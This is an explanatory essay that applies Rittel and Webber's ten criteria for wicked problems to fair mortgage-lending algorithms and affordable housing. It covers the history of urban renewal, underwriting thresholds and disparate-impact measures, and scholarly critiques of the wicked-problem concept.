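# Algorithmic Fairness as a Wicked Problem: Rittel and Webber's Ten Criteria Applied to Fair Lending and Affordable Housing

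## Wicked problems, mortgage algorithms and affordable housing: the background

A wicked problem is a social policy problem that nobody can state definitively. Its solutions can be better or worse but never simply correct, and there is no final test of whether they work. Rittel and Webber (1973) gave the idea its standard form in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. Horst Rittel taught design and Melvin Webber taught city planning at the University of California, Berkeley, and they were writing for planners, who decide where roads go and what may be built on a piece of land.

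Algorithmic fairness is a much younger field. Its researchers ask whether automated decisions about loans, jobs or school places treat people and groups justly, and how to build systems that do. In May 2026, the Cornell information scientists Gosciak, Levy and Koenecke argued in *A Critical Pragmatism Approach for Algorithmic Fairness* that this field faces wicked problems too. They compared fair mortgage lending with affordable housing, using Rittel and Webber's ten criteria. Their premise is that these problems have no solution, and that data scientists could borrow working habits from planners, who have had fifty years to adjust to this.

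### Planning by experts and the protests against it

In the mid-twentieth century, American planners worked largely by what theorists call the rational-comprehensive model. In this model, planning was an applied science in which an expert set objectives, drew up alternative plans, measured each plan against the objectives and chose the best. Rittel and Webber described an idealised version in which a planning office would continuously search for goals, identify problems, forecast changes outside its control, invent strategies, simulate their consequences, compare the forecasts, and monitor results to correct its errors. They thought such a system was unattainable and were not sure it was desirable.

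Rittel and Webber credited professionals such as engineers and health officials with paving the streets, piping in clean water, laying sewers and nearly wiping out the most feared diseases. Efficiency (doing a specified task with few resources) was a sensible test for this work because hardly anybody disputed the task. Problems arose when professionals applied the same test to questions about who gets what.

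Urban renewal is the usual example. From 1949 to 1974 the federal government paid cities to clear neighbourhoods that officials had labelled slums or "blighted" and to redevelop the land. Gosciak and colleagues recount that planners of the time relied on systems analysis, computational models and quantified measures. Cities displaced more than 300,000 families between 1955 and 1966 alone, according to the interactive maps in *Renewing Inequality* (Nelson, Cebul and colleagues, 2017). In Baltimore, families of colour made up 74 percent of the more than 8,600 families displaced (University of Richmond, 2017).

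Urban renewal sometimes hit small towns harder than large cities. Hurley (2018), in *Reassessing Urban Renewal in Atlanta and Beyond*, compared Atlanta with College Park, a nearby town of about 23,000 people. Atlanta displaced 4,077 families, 89 percent of them Black, and roughly 7 percent of the city's Black residents lost their homes. College Park displaced only 298 families, but 95 percent were Black, and Hurley estimates that about a quarter of the town's Black residents lost their homes. The estimate assumes three and a half people per family because the records give no family sizes. Federal statisticians counted families but not people who lived alone or businesses. Atlanta's projects removed 431 businesses in ten years. In some projects, surveyors had rated as many as half of the dwellings in standard condition.

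Jane Jacobs, a writer on cities, became the best-known opponent of this kind of planning. She fought Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's public works, over his plans for Greenwich Village. She also criticised planners who worked from abstract visions of a city with little regard for its history or residents. She saw the city as an "immense laboratory of trial and error".

The rational model's share of the blame for the damage is debatable. Nelson and colleagues point out that the ostensible goal was better housing, but that cities over time used the money for commercial and industrial redevelopment. Most of the cleared areas also lay in districts that a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, had graded "hazardous" or "definitely declining" in the 1930s, and the agency consistently gave those low grades to places where Black, Jewish or other minority residents lived. A planner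 with better models and the same goals might well have cleared the same blocks. Urban renewal therefore illustrates a dispute over goals at least as well as it illustrates the limits of calculation. Rittel and Webber were concerned with goals from the start. Their paper opens with the public's revolt against professionals, who faced protests in the courts, the streets and political campaigns over school programmes, redevelopment, policing, welfare offices and highway routes.

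### Tame and wicked problems

The term "wicked problem" appeared in print six years before Rittel and Webber's paper. In *Wicked Problems*, a guest editorial in *Management Science*, Churchman (1967) credits the term to a recent seminar of Rittel's. It was meant to describe social problems that are ill-formulated, with confusing information and many clients and decision makers who hold conflicting values.

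C. West Churchman, also at Berkeley, worried about his own profession, operations research, which applies mathematics to management decisions. Its practitioners tended to find a rational solution to one piece of a wicked problem and leave the rest to a manager. The manager would then see the large computer program and the months of expensive data collection and conclude that most of the problem was under control. Churchman doubted that an honest disclaimer could prevent this. He proposed as a moral principle that it is wrong to tame only part of a wicked problem, though he admitted that many of his colleagues would find the principle ridiculous. A lender may draw the same mistaken conclusion when a vendor presents a "debiased" model.

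Rittel and Webber presented an early version of their paper to a panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Boston in December 1969, and *Policy Sciences* published it in 1973. Their argument depends on a contrast between wicked problems and "tame" or "benign" ones. Their examples of tame problems are solving an equation, working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. In each case the solver knows what the task is and can tell when it is done. Tame problems can still be hard. A chess problem that nearly everyone fails to solve is tame because any competent player can check the answer.

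Rittel and Webber's examples of wicked problems include siting a freeway, adjusting a tax rate, changing a school curriculum and dealing with crime. A highway engineer can calculate how many minutes a freeway route would save. But people along the route may see the problem as noise, lost homes or a divided neighbourhood, and a shopkeeper on the old road has yet another view. Each description of the problem points to a different route, or to no road at all, and once the road opens, nobody can certify that the route was right. Rittel and Webber argue that social problems are never solved: "At best they are only re-solved—over and ..."

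Rittel and Webber used "wicked" in the sense in which a tumour is malignant, a circle vicious or a leprechaun tricky. They said plainly that they did not mean such problems were ethically deplorable, although Churchman had written of their "mischievous and even evil quality". Like Churchman, they thought it morally objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as a tame one, or to tame it too early.

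Rittel and Webber's description of optimisation models also applies to machine learning. Before running such a model, an analyst must define the range of possible solutions, the constraints and the measure of performance. Rittel and Webber called making these choices the wicked part, and said it probably matters more than the search for an optimum that follows. A mortgage algorithm is a good example.

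### One mortgage application, from form to decision

Suppose a couple who together earn $7,000 a month before tax want to buy a $300,000 house. They have saved 5 percent of the price, so they need a $285,000 loan. The lender orders their credit reports, in which credit bureaus record past loans, card balances and late payments. A formula turns each report into a credit score, which ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. Mortgage lenders have long relied on an old family of these formulas called Classic FICO, which generally does not count rent paid on time. Gosciak and colleagues cite counting rent as a simple change that could widen access to credit, one that federal agencies resisted until recently.

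The lender then enters the application into an automated underwriting system, software that assesses the risk of the loan. The dominant systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. These systems use credit history, the loan-to-value ratio and the debt-to-income ratio. Here the loan-to-value ratio is $285,000 divided by $300,000, or 95 percent. If the new house would cost the couple $2,300 a month and they already pay $500 a month on a car and credit cards, their debt-to-income ratio is $2,800 divided by $7,000, or 40 percent. Savings left over after the purchase count in their favour.

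Stripped down, the calculation has two steps. The system converts everything in the application, call it *x*, into an estimated probability of default *p(x)*, default being failure to repay as agreed. It then compares the estimate with a threshold *t*, and approves if

*p(x)* ≤ *t*.

Actual systems also apply eligibility rules on top of the risk estimate, and they return a recommendation that a human underwriter can examine further. But a lender who departs from the recommendation may lose the guarantee. Gosciak and colleagues observe that many lenders may therefore keep to federal guidelines even where private companies and nonprofits have developed fairer models.

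Choosing the better of two predictive models is a tame problem, because an analyst can compare each model's predicted defaults with what borrowers later did. The comparison covers only people who got a loan, since nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Choosing the threshold *t* is not tame. A lower *t* means the lender turns away more people who would have repaid, while a higher *t* means more loans fail, and then the lender loses money and the borrower loses a home. Repayment records cannot settle how to weigh one error against the other. If one group of applicants has thinner credit files or smaller savings on average, perhaps because of how cities and lenders treated their parents, a lender using a single *t* will usually approve that group less often.

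### Discrimination law and the measurement of gaps

Three federal statutes govern fair lending in the US. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing, including mortgages, on grounds such as race, religion, sex and national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which the federal rule Regulation B implements, forbids discrimination in every kind of credit and adds grounds such as age and marital status. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires most lenders to disclose data on the applications they receive and their decisions. Researchers get most of their evidence on mortgage disparities from these data.

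A protected group is one that these laws cover, defined by a trait such as race or sex. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination against such a group. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to the group, as when a loan officer asks Black applicants for more paperwork. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to the group from a rule that is neutral on its face. For example, a lender might refuse all mortgages below $100,000 because small loans earn little. The rule doesn't mention race, but if Black buyers in that city more often buy cheaper houses, it will exclude them more often. A disparate impact claim then depends on whether the lender has a good business reason for the rule and whether another policy would have served that purpose with less harm. In credit law, this doctrine is called the effects test, and the 2026 changes to that law bear on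 its standing.

The goals of avoiding disparate treatment and avoiding disparate impact conflict when software makes the lending decision. Removing race from the inputs guards against the most obvious form of disparate treatment but does not address disparate impact, because income, savings and address are all correlated with race. Setting a more lenient threshold for the disadvantaged group would narrow the gap in outcomes but would also treat people differently by race.

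To measure a gap, analysts usually start with the approval rate, the share of a group's applications that the lender approves. The adverse impact ratio divides one such rate by another:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group.

If a lender approves 600 of 1,000 Black applicants and 800 of 1,000 white applicants, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, which is below the common benchmark of four-fifths, or 0.80. The benchmark comes from employment law. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rough screen for hiring tests, and people who audit credit models borrowed it. In lending it is a rule of thumb, and a ratio below it is a reason to investigate further rather than proof of a violation.

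The rule is also fairly easy to satisfy when approval rates are high. If a lender approves 90 percent of one group and 95 percent of the other, the ratio is about 0.95, well above the threshold, but applicants in the first group are rejected twice as often (10 percent against 5). Neither comparison accounts for differences in income or debt between the groups, and people disagree about whether it should.

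### Affordable housing

US housing programmes typically treat a home as affordable if it costs no more than 30 percent of a family's income, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research office of the US Congress. A household that pays more than 30 percent is "cost-burdened", and one that pays more than half is "severely cost-burdened".

By that measure, a record 22.7 million renter households, 49 percent of the total, were cost-burdened in 2024, up 7.9 million from 2001, according to the Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies' *Six Takeaways from America's Rental Housing 2026* (2026). Of the 22.7 million, 12.1 million were severely burdened. Between 2001 and 2024, rents rose 30 percent after inflation, while renters' incomes rose 9 percent. According to Harati (2026), in *JCHS's 2026 State of the Nation's Housing Report*, rents fell 0.5 percent over the year to early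 2026, but asking rents for professionally managed apartments were still 29 percent above their 2020 level.

The 30 percent line is as much a convention as the four-fifths line. It counts a well-paid couple who choose an expensive flat as burdened, but not a poor family paying 28 percent, even if they have too little left for food. Other measures describe a different problem. *It's getting harder to afford rent in the U.S.* (Lang, 2026) reports survey research in which one in five renters had trouble paying for housing in full and on time in 2025, with the difficulty spreading to higher income brackets. *NLIHC Releases The Gap 2026* (National Low Income Housing Coalition, 2026) instead counts homes. It finds a shortage of 7.2 million rental homes for households at or below the poverty line or 30 percent of the local median income, whichever is higher, with 35 affordable and available for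 every 100 such households. An official could reasonably decide to raise tenants' incomes based on the 30 percent line, or to build more homes based on the shortage.

Governments have four main tools:

- Subsidised construction lowers the cost of building homes that then rent below the market rate, in the United States mostly through the Low-Income Housing Tax Credit, whose main allocation Congress permanently raised by 12 percent in 2025.
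- Vouchers pay part of a tenant's rent to a private landlord, but three in four households eligible for federal rental assistance receive none, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *The Gap* (2026).
- Upzoning changes land-use rules so that more homes may be built on a plot, in the hope that extra supply will hold rents down, and it often meets resistance from residents who fear displacement or a changed neighbourhood.
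- Rent control limits how much a landlord may charge or how fast the rent may rise.

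## The ten criteria applied to both cases

Rittel and Webber wrote that wicked problems have "at least ten" distinguishing properties, and they listed ten. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Gosciak and colleagues give two examples of each, one from affordable housing and one from the design of a fair mortgage-lending algorithm. The housing and lending examples in the list below come from that appendix, while those about chess, poverty, freeways and street crime come from Rittel and Webber's 1973 paper.

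### The list

Criterion 1 is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Rittel and Webber argue that nobody knows what information to gather without already having a remedy in mind. Someone who traces poverty to a lack of skills, for example, will study schools. People variously blame high housing costs on limited public funding, zoning, racial discrimination or redlining (the practice of marking minority neighbourhoods as bad risks for loans), and each explanation suggests a somewhat different policy. In lending, some people would call an algorithm fair if it makes the same prediction for two applicants who differ only in race. Others want the lender to correct for race, to make up for past exclusion from homeownership.

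Unlike chess problems, wicked problems have no stopping rule, or point at which they are clearly solved (criterion 2). Planners never understand the problem well enough, and its causes and effects have no end, so more work might always produce a better plan. They stop because they run out of time, money or patience. Officials who build homes with federal tax credits may meet their targets, yet with new funding or more ingenuity they might have built more homes, or better or cheaper ones. Similarly, a lender's data scientists may clean the training data until the predictions are accurate and unbiased, but a racial gap in homeownership will probably remain. The lender could narrow it further by using different risk thresholds for disadvantaged groups, or through a special purpose credit program, which extends credit to an underserved group, for example by helping with down payments.

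Criterion 3 is that solutions are good or bad rather than true or false. Many parties have an equal claim to judge a social policy, and none of them can decide which answer is correct, whereas any qualified chemist can check the proposed structure of a compound. People therefore judge a housing plan by their own expertise, values and ideology, and they often disagree. Engineers may prefer to fix a lending algorithm with technical debiasing, while policymakers look for better outcomes.

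Under criterion 4, a solution to a wicked problem has no immediate and no ultimate test. A policy has consequences over a practically unlimited time, and the later ones may outweigh the early benefits. With a new housing policy, the public expense and the neighbours' opposition come first, while any gains in stability, employment and health come later and are harder to measure. To measure a lending algorithm's effects, an analyst must separate them from everything else that happened to borrowers in the meantime. Behaviour also changes, so later data may be quite unlike the data on which developers trained the model. Gosciak and colleagues cite Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches and went wrong in this way.

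Criterion 5 is that every solution is a "one-shot operation". A city cannot build a freeway as a test and easily correct it afterward, and pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adult life. Attempts to repair the damage pose further wicked problems. Unstable and expensive housing is a risk factor for serious illness and death, and it affects wealth and schooling, so officials cannot freely try out policies and keep the best one. A biased lending algorithm costs money to build and deploy, and the families it shuts out may lose stable housing and the chance to build wealth.

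Criterion 6 is that nobody can list all the possible solutions to a wicked problem, or all the permissible moves. Chess, by contrast, has a finite set of rules. For street crime, Rittel and Webber could suggest disarming the police, repealing the laws that define the crimes or giving would-be thieves free loot, and no rule excludes them. In housing, the examples are cooperatives, land trusts and "half a house", where a builder puts up half of a home cheaply and the family finishes it. In lending, researchers have proposed building the idea of reparations into decisions to deny loans.

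Under criterion 7, every wicked problem is essentially unique. However many similarities two cases share, a further difference may matter more than all of them. For instance, San Francisco's subway design may not suit a city whose commuters live and travel differently. Housing policies also depend on local politics, history, job markets and land values. A lender can reuse parts of an earlier method, but the available data, the organisation and the stakeholders' values will differ. Leaving race out of the model may remove the bias in one setting but not in another where other inputs correlate with race.

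Criterion 8 is that every wicked problem can be considered a symptom of another. Street crime, for example, may be a symptom of poverty, permissiveness or even wealth, and logic does not determine the level at which to intervene. Broad problems are harder to act on, but a small fix at a lower level may make things worse. In Rittel and Webber's example, an office computerises a procedure, which makes the work cheaper but the organisation harder to change. High housing costs are related to income inequality, limited public funding and redlining. Gaps in homeownership go back to housing discrimination, predatory lending and barriers to building wealth, which in turn bias the data lenders use to train their algorithms.

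Criterion 9 is that people can explain a wicked problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy. In science, a hypothesis is false if an effect that it says must occur under certain conditions does not occur under them. But if a city hires more police and crime does not fall, officials can still maintain that more police reduce crime, by saying that crime would otherwise have been higher or that it is too early to tell. If a subsidised housing programme disappoints, the reason may be that rents did not fall for the neediest tenants, or that the new buildings displaced existing affordable homes. Developers can trace bias in a lending algorithm to disparities in the data, the choice of variables, data cleaning, modelling decisions or changes after deployment, and people tend to pick the explanation that fits their world view.

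Criterion 10 is that the planner has no right to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper described scientific hypotheses as proposals offered for refutation, and scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails if the colleague followed the rules. Planners, however, are held responsible for how their plans affect people. Gosciak and colleagues infer that housing officials, with little money and great need to meet, may settle for small improvements such as more rental assistance and may distrust universal solutions. People who build lending algorithms must also keep in mind that their work directly affects individuals and communities.

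### How the criteria depend on one another

Fair lending matches all ten criteria, but this is weaker evidence that it is a wicked problem than it would be if the criteria were independent. Rittel and Webber derive criterion 2 partly from criterion 1. If understanding a problem and solving it are the same activity, and nobody can say when they understand it fully, then nobody can say when they have solved it. They also derive criterion 9 partly from criteria 5 and 7. Officials can keep defending an explanation after it fails because they cannot rerun the experiment (criterion 5) and no other city is similar enough to provide a conclusive test (criterion 7).

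Rittel and Webber don't spell out some other links between the criteria. Criterion 1 depends on criterion 6, since a complete formulation would require an inventory of every conceivable solution, and criterion 6 is that no such inventory exists. The endless chains of cause and effect behind criterion 2 also underlie criterion 4, which concerns their consequences, and criterion 8, which concerns their causes. They matter for criterion 5 too, because a mistake does more harm the longer its effects last. Most of the criteria, with uniqueness (criterion 7) as the main exception, seem to follow from two assumptions: people judge outcomes by different values, and the effects of a policy keep spreading through connected systems.

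Suppose, for illustration, that a randomly chosen policy problem has an even chance of meeting any one criterion. If the ten criteria were independent, the problem would meet all of them with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and a perfect score would be remarkable. If all ten follow from three independent assumptions, each with an even chance of holding, the probability is (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. Even 1 in 8 is too low on Rittel and Webber's view, because they thought that "nearly all public policy issues" were wicked, so a perfect score for fair lending is predictable from the fact that it is a public policy issue.

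The criteria can also conflict. Under criterion 10, Gosciak and colleagues describe careful housing officials who settle for incremental change. Under criterion 8, Rittel and Webber criticise incrementalism, the doctrine of small steps, and recommend settling a problem on as high a level as possible. A lender that starts counting rent payments in credit scores is taking a cautious and probably helpful step, but it may also be prolonging the life of a scoring system that should be abandoned. The criteria include no rule for deciding which consideration should take priority.

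### What a failed match would look like

The appendix illustrates the criteria but does not test them. For each criterion, Gosciak and colleagues looked for a way in which housing and lending fit, and they found one. They did not try the criteria on a problem they expected not to fit, and they did not say what would have ruled a problem out. But they present the table as a way to formalise the overlap between two disciplines, and one worked example per cell is enough for that.

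Calculating the annual percentage rate on a mortgage, which combines the interest and certain fees into one yearly figure, would be a good control case. Regulators prescribe the formula, so the task has a definitive formulation. The calculation comes to an end, any accountant can check the answer, and the lender can correct a mistake before anyone signs. Criteria 1 to 5 therefore do not apply. A determined reader could still argue that criterion 8 does, by calling the borrower's need for such a figure a symptom of confusing loan contracts. If a criterion fits even this problem, it does little to distinguish wicked problems from tame ones.

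In fair lending, criterion 2 would not hold if the law set a numerical standard, lenders who met it had no further duty, and people accepted that as final. Criterion 4 would not hold if the parties agreed on a measure in advance and the result settled their dispute within, say, three years. Criterion 5 would not hold if lenders could learn what they needed from trials that harmed no applicant. Criterion 7 would not hold if a remedy that worked at one bank reliably worked at others. Some of these conditions concern law and agreement, and others concern facts about borrowers and banks. Finding an example that fits a criterion does not rule out any of them.

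The result also depends on which problem the criteria are applied to. Predicting who will default, choosing an approval threshold and closing the racial gap in homeownership are different tasks, and the lending entries in the appendix move between them. The entry for criterion 4 is mostly about the algorithm and its data, whereas the entry for criterion 8 starts from disparities in homeownership. Someone who considered only prediction would find fewer matches, while someone who considered only homeownership would find more, but most of those would hold even if lenders had never used computers.

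The criteria also fit only partly in other work on AI. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) applies them to a set of large open questions about AI. Redefining what it means to be human, for example, has no stopping rule. Problems that directly invoke human values are the better candidates for wickedness, because people who want AI surveillance to shield a ruling elite would count very different breakthroughs as progress than other people would. But the paper concludes that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the problems are not wicked, so some of them might be solved.

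The fairness problem in lending can also be stated precisely: keep the adverse impact ratio at or above 0.80 while turning away as few likely repayers as possible. A computer can work on that version. Rittel and Webber would answer that choosing the ratio and the 0.80 threshold was the wicked part. The two positions are compatible, because a problem can be tame for people who have agreed on a precise version and still be wicked for everyone who has not.

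Strauß (2021), in *Deep Automation Bias*, considers a similar objection: engineers might say that AI systems do have definitive formulations, clear rules and boundaries. Strauß accepts this for a system viewed purely as technology, and concedes that the criteria may matter less to machine-learning developers, but argues that AI systems interact so much with their surroundings that it makes no sense to treat them as closed. This is reasonable, but it locates the wicked problem in the algorithm's use rather than in the algorithm itself.

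### Reasons for the comparison, and its limits

Besides the ten criteria, Gosciak and colleagues base the analogy on similarities between planners and designers of algorithms. Both allocate scarce goods, such as homes, loans, jobs or help to prevent eviction. (They mostly set aside harms of representation, as when a search engine returns demeaning results about a group.) Planners respond to broad social problems in particular places, much as data scientists adapt general software to particular organisations. Both professions also span the public and private sectors, so a planner may work for a property developer and a data scientist for a city.

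They also see the same history in both fields. They compare mathematical definitions of fairness to the rational-comprehensive model of planning. They compare later work on fairness, which takes in law, philosophy and social context, to planners' turn towards practical experience after the failures of urban renewal. The parallel is suggestive, but two professions can make the same mistake while facing different kinds of problem.

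Gosciak and colleagues admit that differences in motives limit the comparison between planning and data science. Planning is usually more local, and the public officials involved may already think in terms of justice and equity. A data scientist's employer may care more about scale, computing costs and accuracy. The researchers therefore expect their four recommendations to practitioners to work best where there is "at least some commitment to developing fairer algorithms" and people disagree about how to do it.

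This is a serious restriction for mortgage lending. They rate their paper's three case studies by how far current practice reflects broad, context-sensitive ideas of fairness. Mortgage lending gets "low", New York's school-matching system gets "moderate", and a project with activists who document killings of women gets "high". They describe lenders as aiming to reduce risk, and they think technical proposals may have little effect without changes in federal policy. They expect their advice to be easier to follow in the other two cases than in mortgage lending, which is their worked example of a wicked problem.

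### Earlier uses of the term in work on AI

Other researchers had already called such problems wicked, and they drew different lessons from the idea. In *How smart should a city be*, an excerpt from a 2019 book, Ben Green draws on Rittel and Webber to argue that it makes no sense to speak of optimal solutions to social problems. Green criticizes what the book calls "tech goggles", the belief that technology offers neutral and optimal answers to social problems and is the main cause of social change. Green argues that people who see a city this way notice only the problems that technology can solve.

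Chapter 7 of Green's *The Smart Enough City* (MIT Press) contains a good illustration of criterion 4, borrowed from the political scientist James C. Scott. Around 1800, German officials who feared a wood shortage cleared mixed forests and planted uniform rows of trees to maximise timber. Production rose sharply, and other countries copied the method. After one or two generations of trees, roughly a century, production fell severely and some forests died, because the foresters had removed the plants and animals that kept the soil rich. Anyone who evaluated the policy after forty years would probably have called it a great success.

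Green's first principle for cities is to address complex problems instead of solving artificially simple ones. In the same chapter, Green compares technology companies' plans for cities with those of mid-century planners such as Robert Moses. This warning from planning history came seven years before the 2026 paper by Gosciak and colleagues. They add the theory that planners developed after the mid-century, above all critical pragmatism, John Forester's approach to planning, which is based on practice, deliberation and attention to power.

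Scantamburlo (2021), in *Non-empirical problems in fair machine learning*, relies most on criterion 2. Most research in the field treats fairness as something to measure and optimise, and Scantamburlo argues that this leaves out questions that cannot be answered by measurement. In simulations of bail decisions, for example, a predictive model could reduce crime by up to 24.8 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42 percent without increasing crime. A judge or legislature can use the model to compare the likely effects of each option, but must still choose between them.

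Scantamburlo draws a hopeful lesson from the lack of a stopping rule. If every solution is incomplete, researchers should value the process over the solution, and the effort to listen to stakeholders and minorities is "even more important than the resulting outcome". This is hard to reconcile with criterion 10, under which planners are responsible for the consequences of their actions, because a lender can hold an exemplary consultation and still deny a couple the loan they need to buy a house.

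Strauß lists all ten properties but uses them to prompt decision makers to ask what AI systems ought to do as well as how they work. His concern is automation bias, people's tendency to rely uncritically on automated output. He cites a hiring system that scored applicants higher if they sat in front of a bookshelf, a flaw that a careless recruiter would pass on. Technical fixes may make the problem worse, since a system that automatically corrects its own bias could become so opaque that nobody can follow either the bias or the correction.

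The idea has since spread to welfare administration. Hatipoğlu, in *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, discusses a British algorithm that flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review. Two-thirds of the claims it referred as high-risk turned out to be legitimate. A more accurate model would lower that share, but somebody would still have to decide how many honest claimants the state may investigate to catch one false claim. Hatipoğlu attributes the wickedness to this kind of disagreement over values rather than to a lack of data.

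None of these arguments needs all ten criteria. Green and Hatipoğlu could make theirs with criterion 3 alone, and Scantamburlo with criterion 2. This fits the suspicion that most of the criteria rest on a few assumptions.

### The moral claim about taming

Rittel and Webber say just before criterion 1 that it is morally objectionable to tame a wicked problem prematurely or to refuse to recognise that a problem is wicked. They give no separate argument for this and only suggest that the reader may agree, but the criteria that follow support it. A planner who mistakes a new problem for a familiar one may apply a harmful remedy (criterion 7), and one who fixes a symptom may entrench its cause (criterion 8). In both cases, other people live with the results (criterion 10).

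A data scientist who picks a fairness measure because the software offers it, before anyone has asked which gap matters and to whom, would be taming the lending problem prematurely. Somebody has to tame it eventually, because a lender needs some threshold to decide on this week's applications. Rittel and Webber allow for this when they observe that the methods of operations research become usable once a problem is tame. But they wanted argument first, in which the participants gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution while criticising one another's judgements.

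Rittel and Webber do not say how much argument is enough, and by criterion 2 they cannot, because nothing marks the point at which people understand a wicked problem well enough. Waiting also harms some applicants, because while agencies, banks and advocates discuss how to score credit, lenders keep rejecting people whose rent payments would have counted in their favour. The moral claim therefore cannot be a ban on simple models. It might still require people who simplify a problem to disclose what they left out, although Churchman had doubts about such disclaimers.

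## Objections to the concept, and a survey that tested it

Fair lending meets all ten criteria, but most public controversies would too, and many policy researchers doubt that the list identifies a distinct kind of problem. Some would drop the word "wicked", while others would grade problems as more or less wicked, an approach that suits mortgage lending fairly well.

### Whether wicked problems are a separate kind

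Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing ‘wickedness’*, reject the concept outright. They treat a problem as someone's judgement that there is a gap between how things are and how they ought to be. People can change such judgements, so wickedness cannot be a fixed property of mortgage lending the way malignancy is a property of a tumour.

Part of their argument comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1973 distinguished well-structured problems from ill-structured ones. Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, interpret Simon as saying that most problems are ill-structured, and that the well-structured ones began that way. Professionals spent years splitting them into parts and agreeing on constraints, until what remained looked like a textbook exercise. The annual percentage rate on a mortgage is an example. American lenders once quoted interest in several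 incompatible ways, and the calculation is tame today because Congress, after years of argument, required a standard disclosure in 1968.

Turnbull and Hoppe replace wickedness with "problematicity", the distance between the people who inquire into a problem. This distance is mainly political, and problematicity is high only when the parties remain too far apart to reach even a partial answer. Practitioners reduce it by closing some sub-questions, so that people can act, while opening others. For example, a bank and a civil rights group may never agree on what the bank owes for redlining, but they might agree this year that rent payments should count towards a credit score.

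This view also complicates Rittel and Webber's warning against premature taming. Hoppe and Turnbull describe a tendency to treat problems as structured, because powerful people can exploit the common preference for simplicity. A problem may therefore look tame only because those who reject the official definition have no say. "Blight" was one such official definition. Surveyors could record it house by house, but residents might have named a quite different problem.

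The best reply is to concede half of the objection. According to *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems through the Cybernetic Concepts of Variety and Constraint*, "wicked" and "tame" describe how many possibilities open up as people perceive a problem and respond to it, not the problem itself or the situation in which it arises. But the difference is still one of type. When residents along a freeway route change their minds about what is wrong, the range of remedies changes too, whereas a chess player who reconsiders a move does not change the rules.

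Human constructions can also be hard to change. People drew the boundaries between plots of land and could redraw them, but in the meantime a builder has to respect them. A data scientist at a bank is in much the same position with old disputes about what fair lending requires. Turnbull and Hoppe are probably right that wickedness is not built into lending, but the people who work there may still be unable to remove it by redefining the problem.

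### Whether scientific problems are any tamer

Rittel and Webber thought that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail". In the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos answer that this was hardly true in 1973 and is even less true now. Social scientists have since measured the effects of many policies. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, for example, received the 2019 economics Nobel for their field experiments on poverty. Arrhenius and Roussos also argue that natural science is less tidy than the chess problem suggests. Climate researchers disagree about how to model climate sensitivity (how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled), and the choice of model has large political consequences.

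The tame problem is therefore a caricature of science. It describes optimisation software more accurately, and this is the part of the contrast that matters for lending algorithms. Field experiments weaken criterion 4 because they can test some policies within a few years. They weaken criterion 3 less, because somebody still has to choose which outcome to measure and decide how much improvement is worth the money.

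Newman and Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, attack the same contrast with three cases in which science is central:

- On climate change, researchers nearly agree about the trend and its causes, but governments have produced weak agreements and still dispute who should act.
- On genetically modified food, American and European officials had the same research and adopted opposite policies. The European Union effectively restricted imports from 1999 to 2010, although European scientists had found no serious health risk. American regulators, for their part, disregarded experts who warned of harm to farming and the environment.
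- On hydraulic fracturing, which releases gas by cracking rock with high-pressure fluid, Quebec imposed a moratorium even though its revenue from mining was falling.

Newman and Head conclude that all policy problems have wicked tendencies and that more information alone will not tame them.

All three cases are famous controversies, so they cannot show how often technical questions cause trouble. Officials settle many technical standards without anyone outside the field noticing. Newman and Head also make little of a distinction in the fracturing case. They accept that scientists should be able to determine the size of any health and environmental hazards. But scientists cannot determine how much hazard the extra gas is worth. The same distinction applies to mortgage underwriting, where better data can improve the estimate of default without bringing anyone closer to agreement on the threshold.

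This supports Gosciak, Levy and Koenecke's view that lending algorithms are more than a technical matter. But it weakens their analogy, because by the ten criteria fracturing would have been as good a comparison as affordable housing.

### What Peters and Tarpey's experts thought

Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, suspected that researchers had stretched the concept to cover issues that were not wicked in any meaningful sense. They surveyed policy experts, who perceived few policy problems, if any, as having all the attributes of wicked problems. Peters and Tarpey concluded that the concept does not seem useful as a strict way to classify problems, but that looking at which attributes a problem has can still help people understand it.

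Having all ten attributes is a demanding standard. Suppose that, for each criterion, 80 percent of experts say that it fits homelessness. If their answers were independent, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, would say yes to all ten. The answers are probably related, because Rittel and Webber derive some criteria from others, so an expert who accepts one criterion should tend to accept those linked to it. The survey result therefore suggests that problems meet some criteria but not others more often than those derivations imply.

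Researchers who apply the list themselves tend to get the opposite result. Gosciak and colleagues found that all ten criteria fit both lending and housing. Stanton and Oliver (2025), in *Public Managers and Wicked Problems of Advancing Social Equity*, likewise report that all ten closely fit the dilemmas of American public managers who try to advance social equity.

Arrhenius and Roussos offer a likely explanation. They call the list of criteria a hodgepodge of truisms, general remarks about decisions and confused points, and they argue that it is vague enough to allow a broad reading, on which all societal problems are wicked, and a narrow one, on which almost none are. Criterion 1 might mean that people describe a problem differently, which is true of nearly everything a government deals with, or that no description could be adequate, which is hard to establish for any problem. Someone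 looking for a match with the criteria will tend towards the broad reading, while an expert who has to answer yes or no may well prefer the narrow one.

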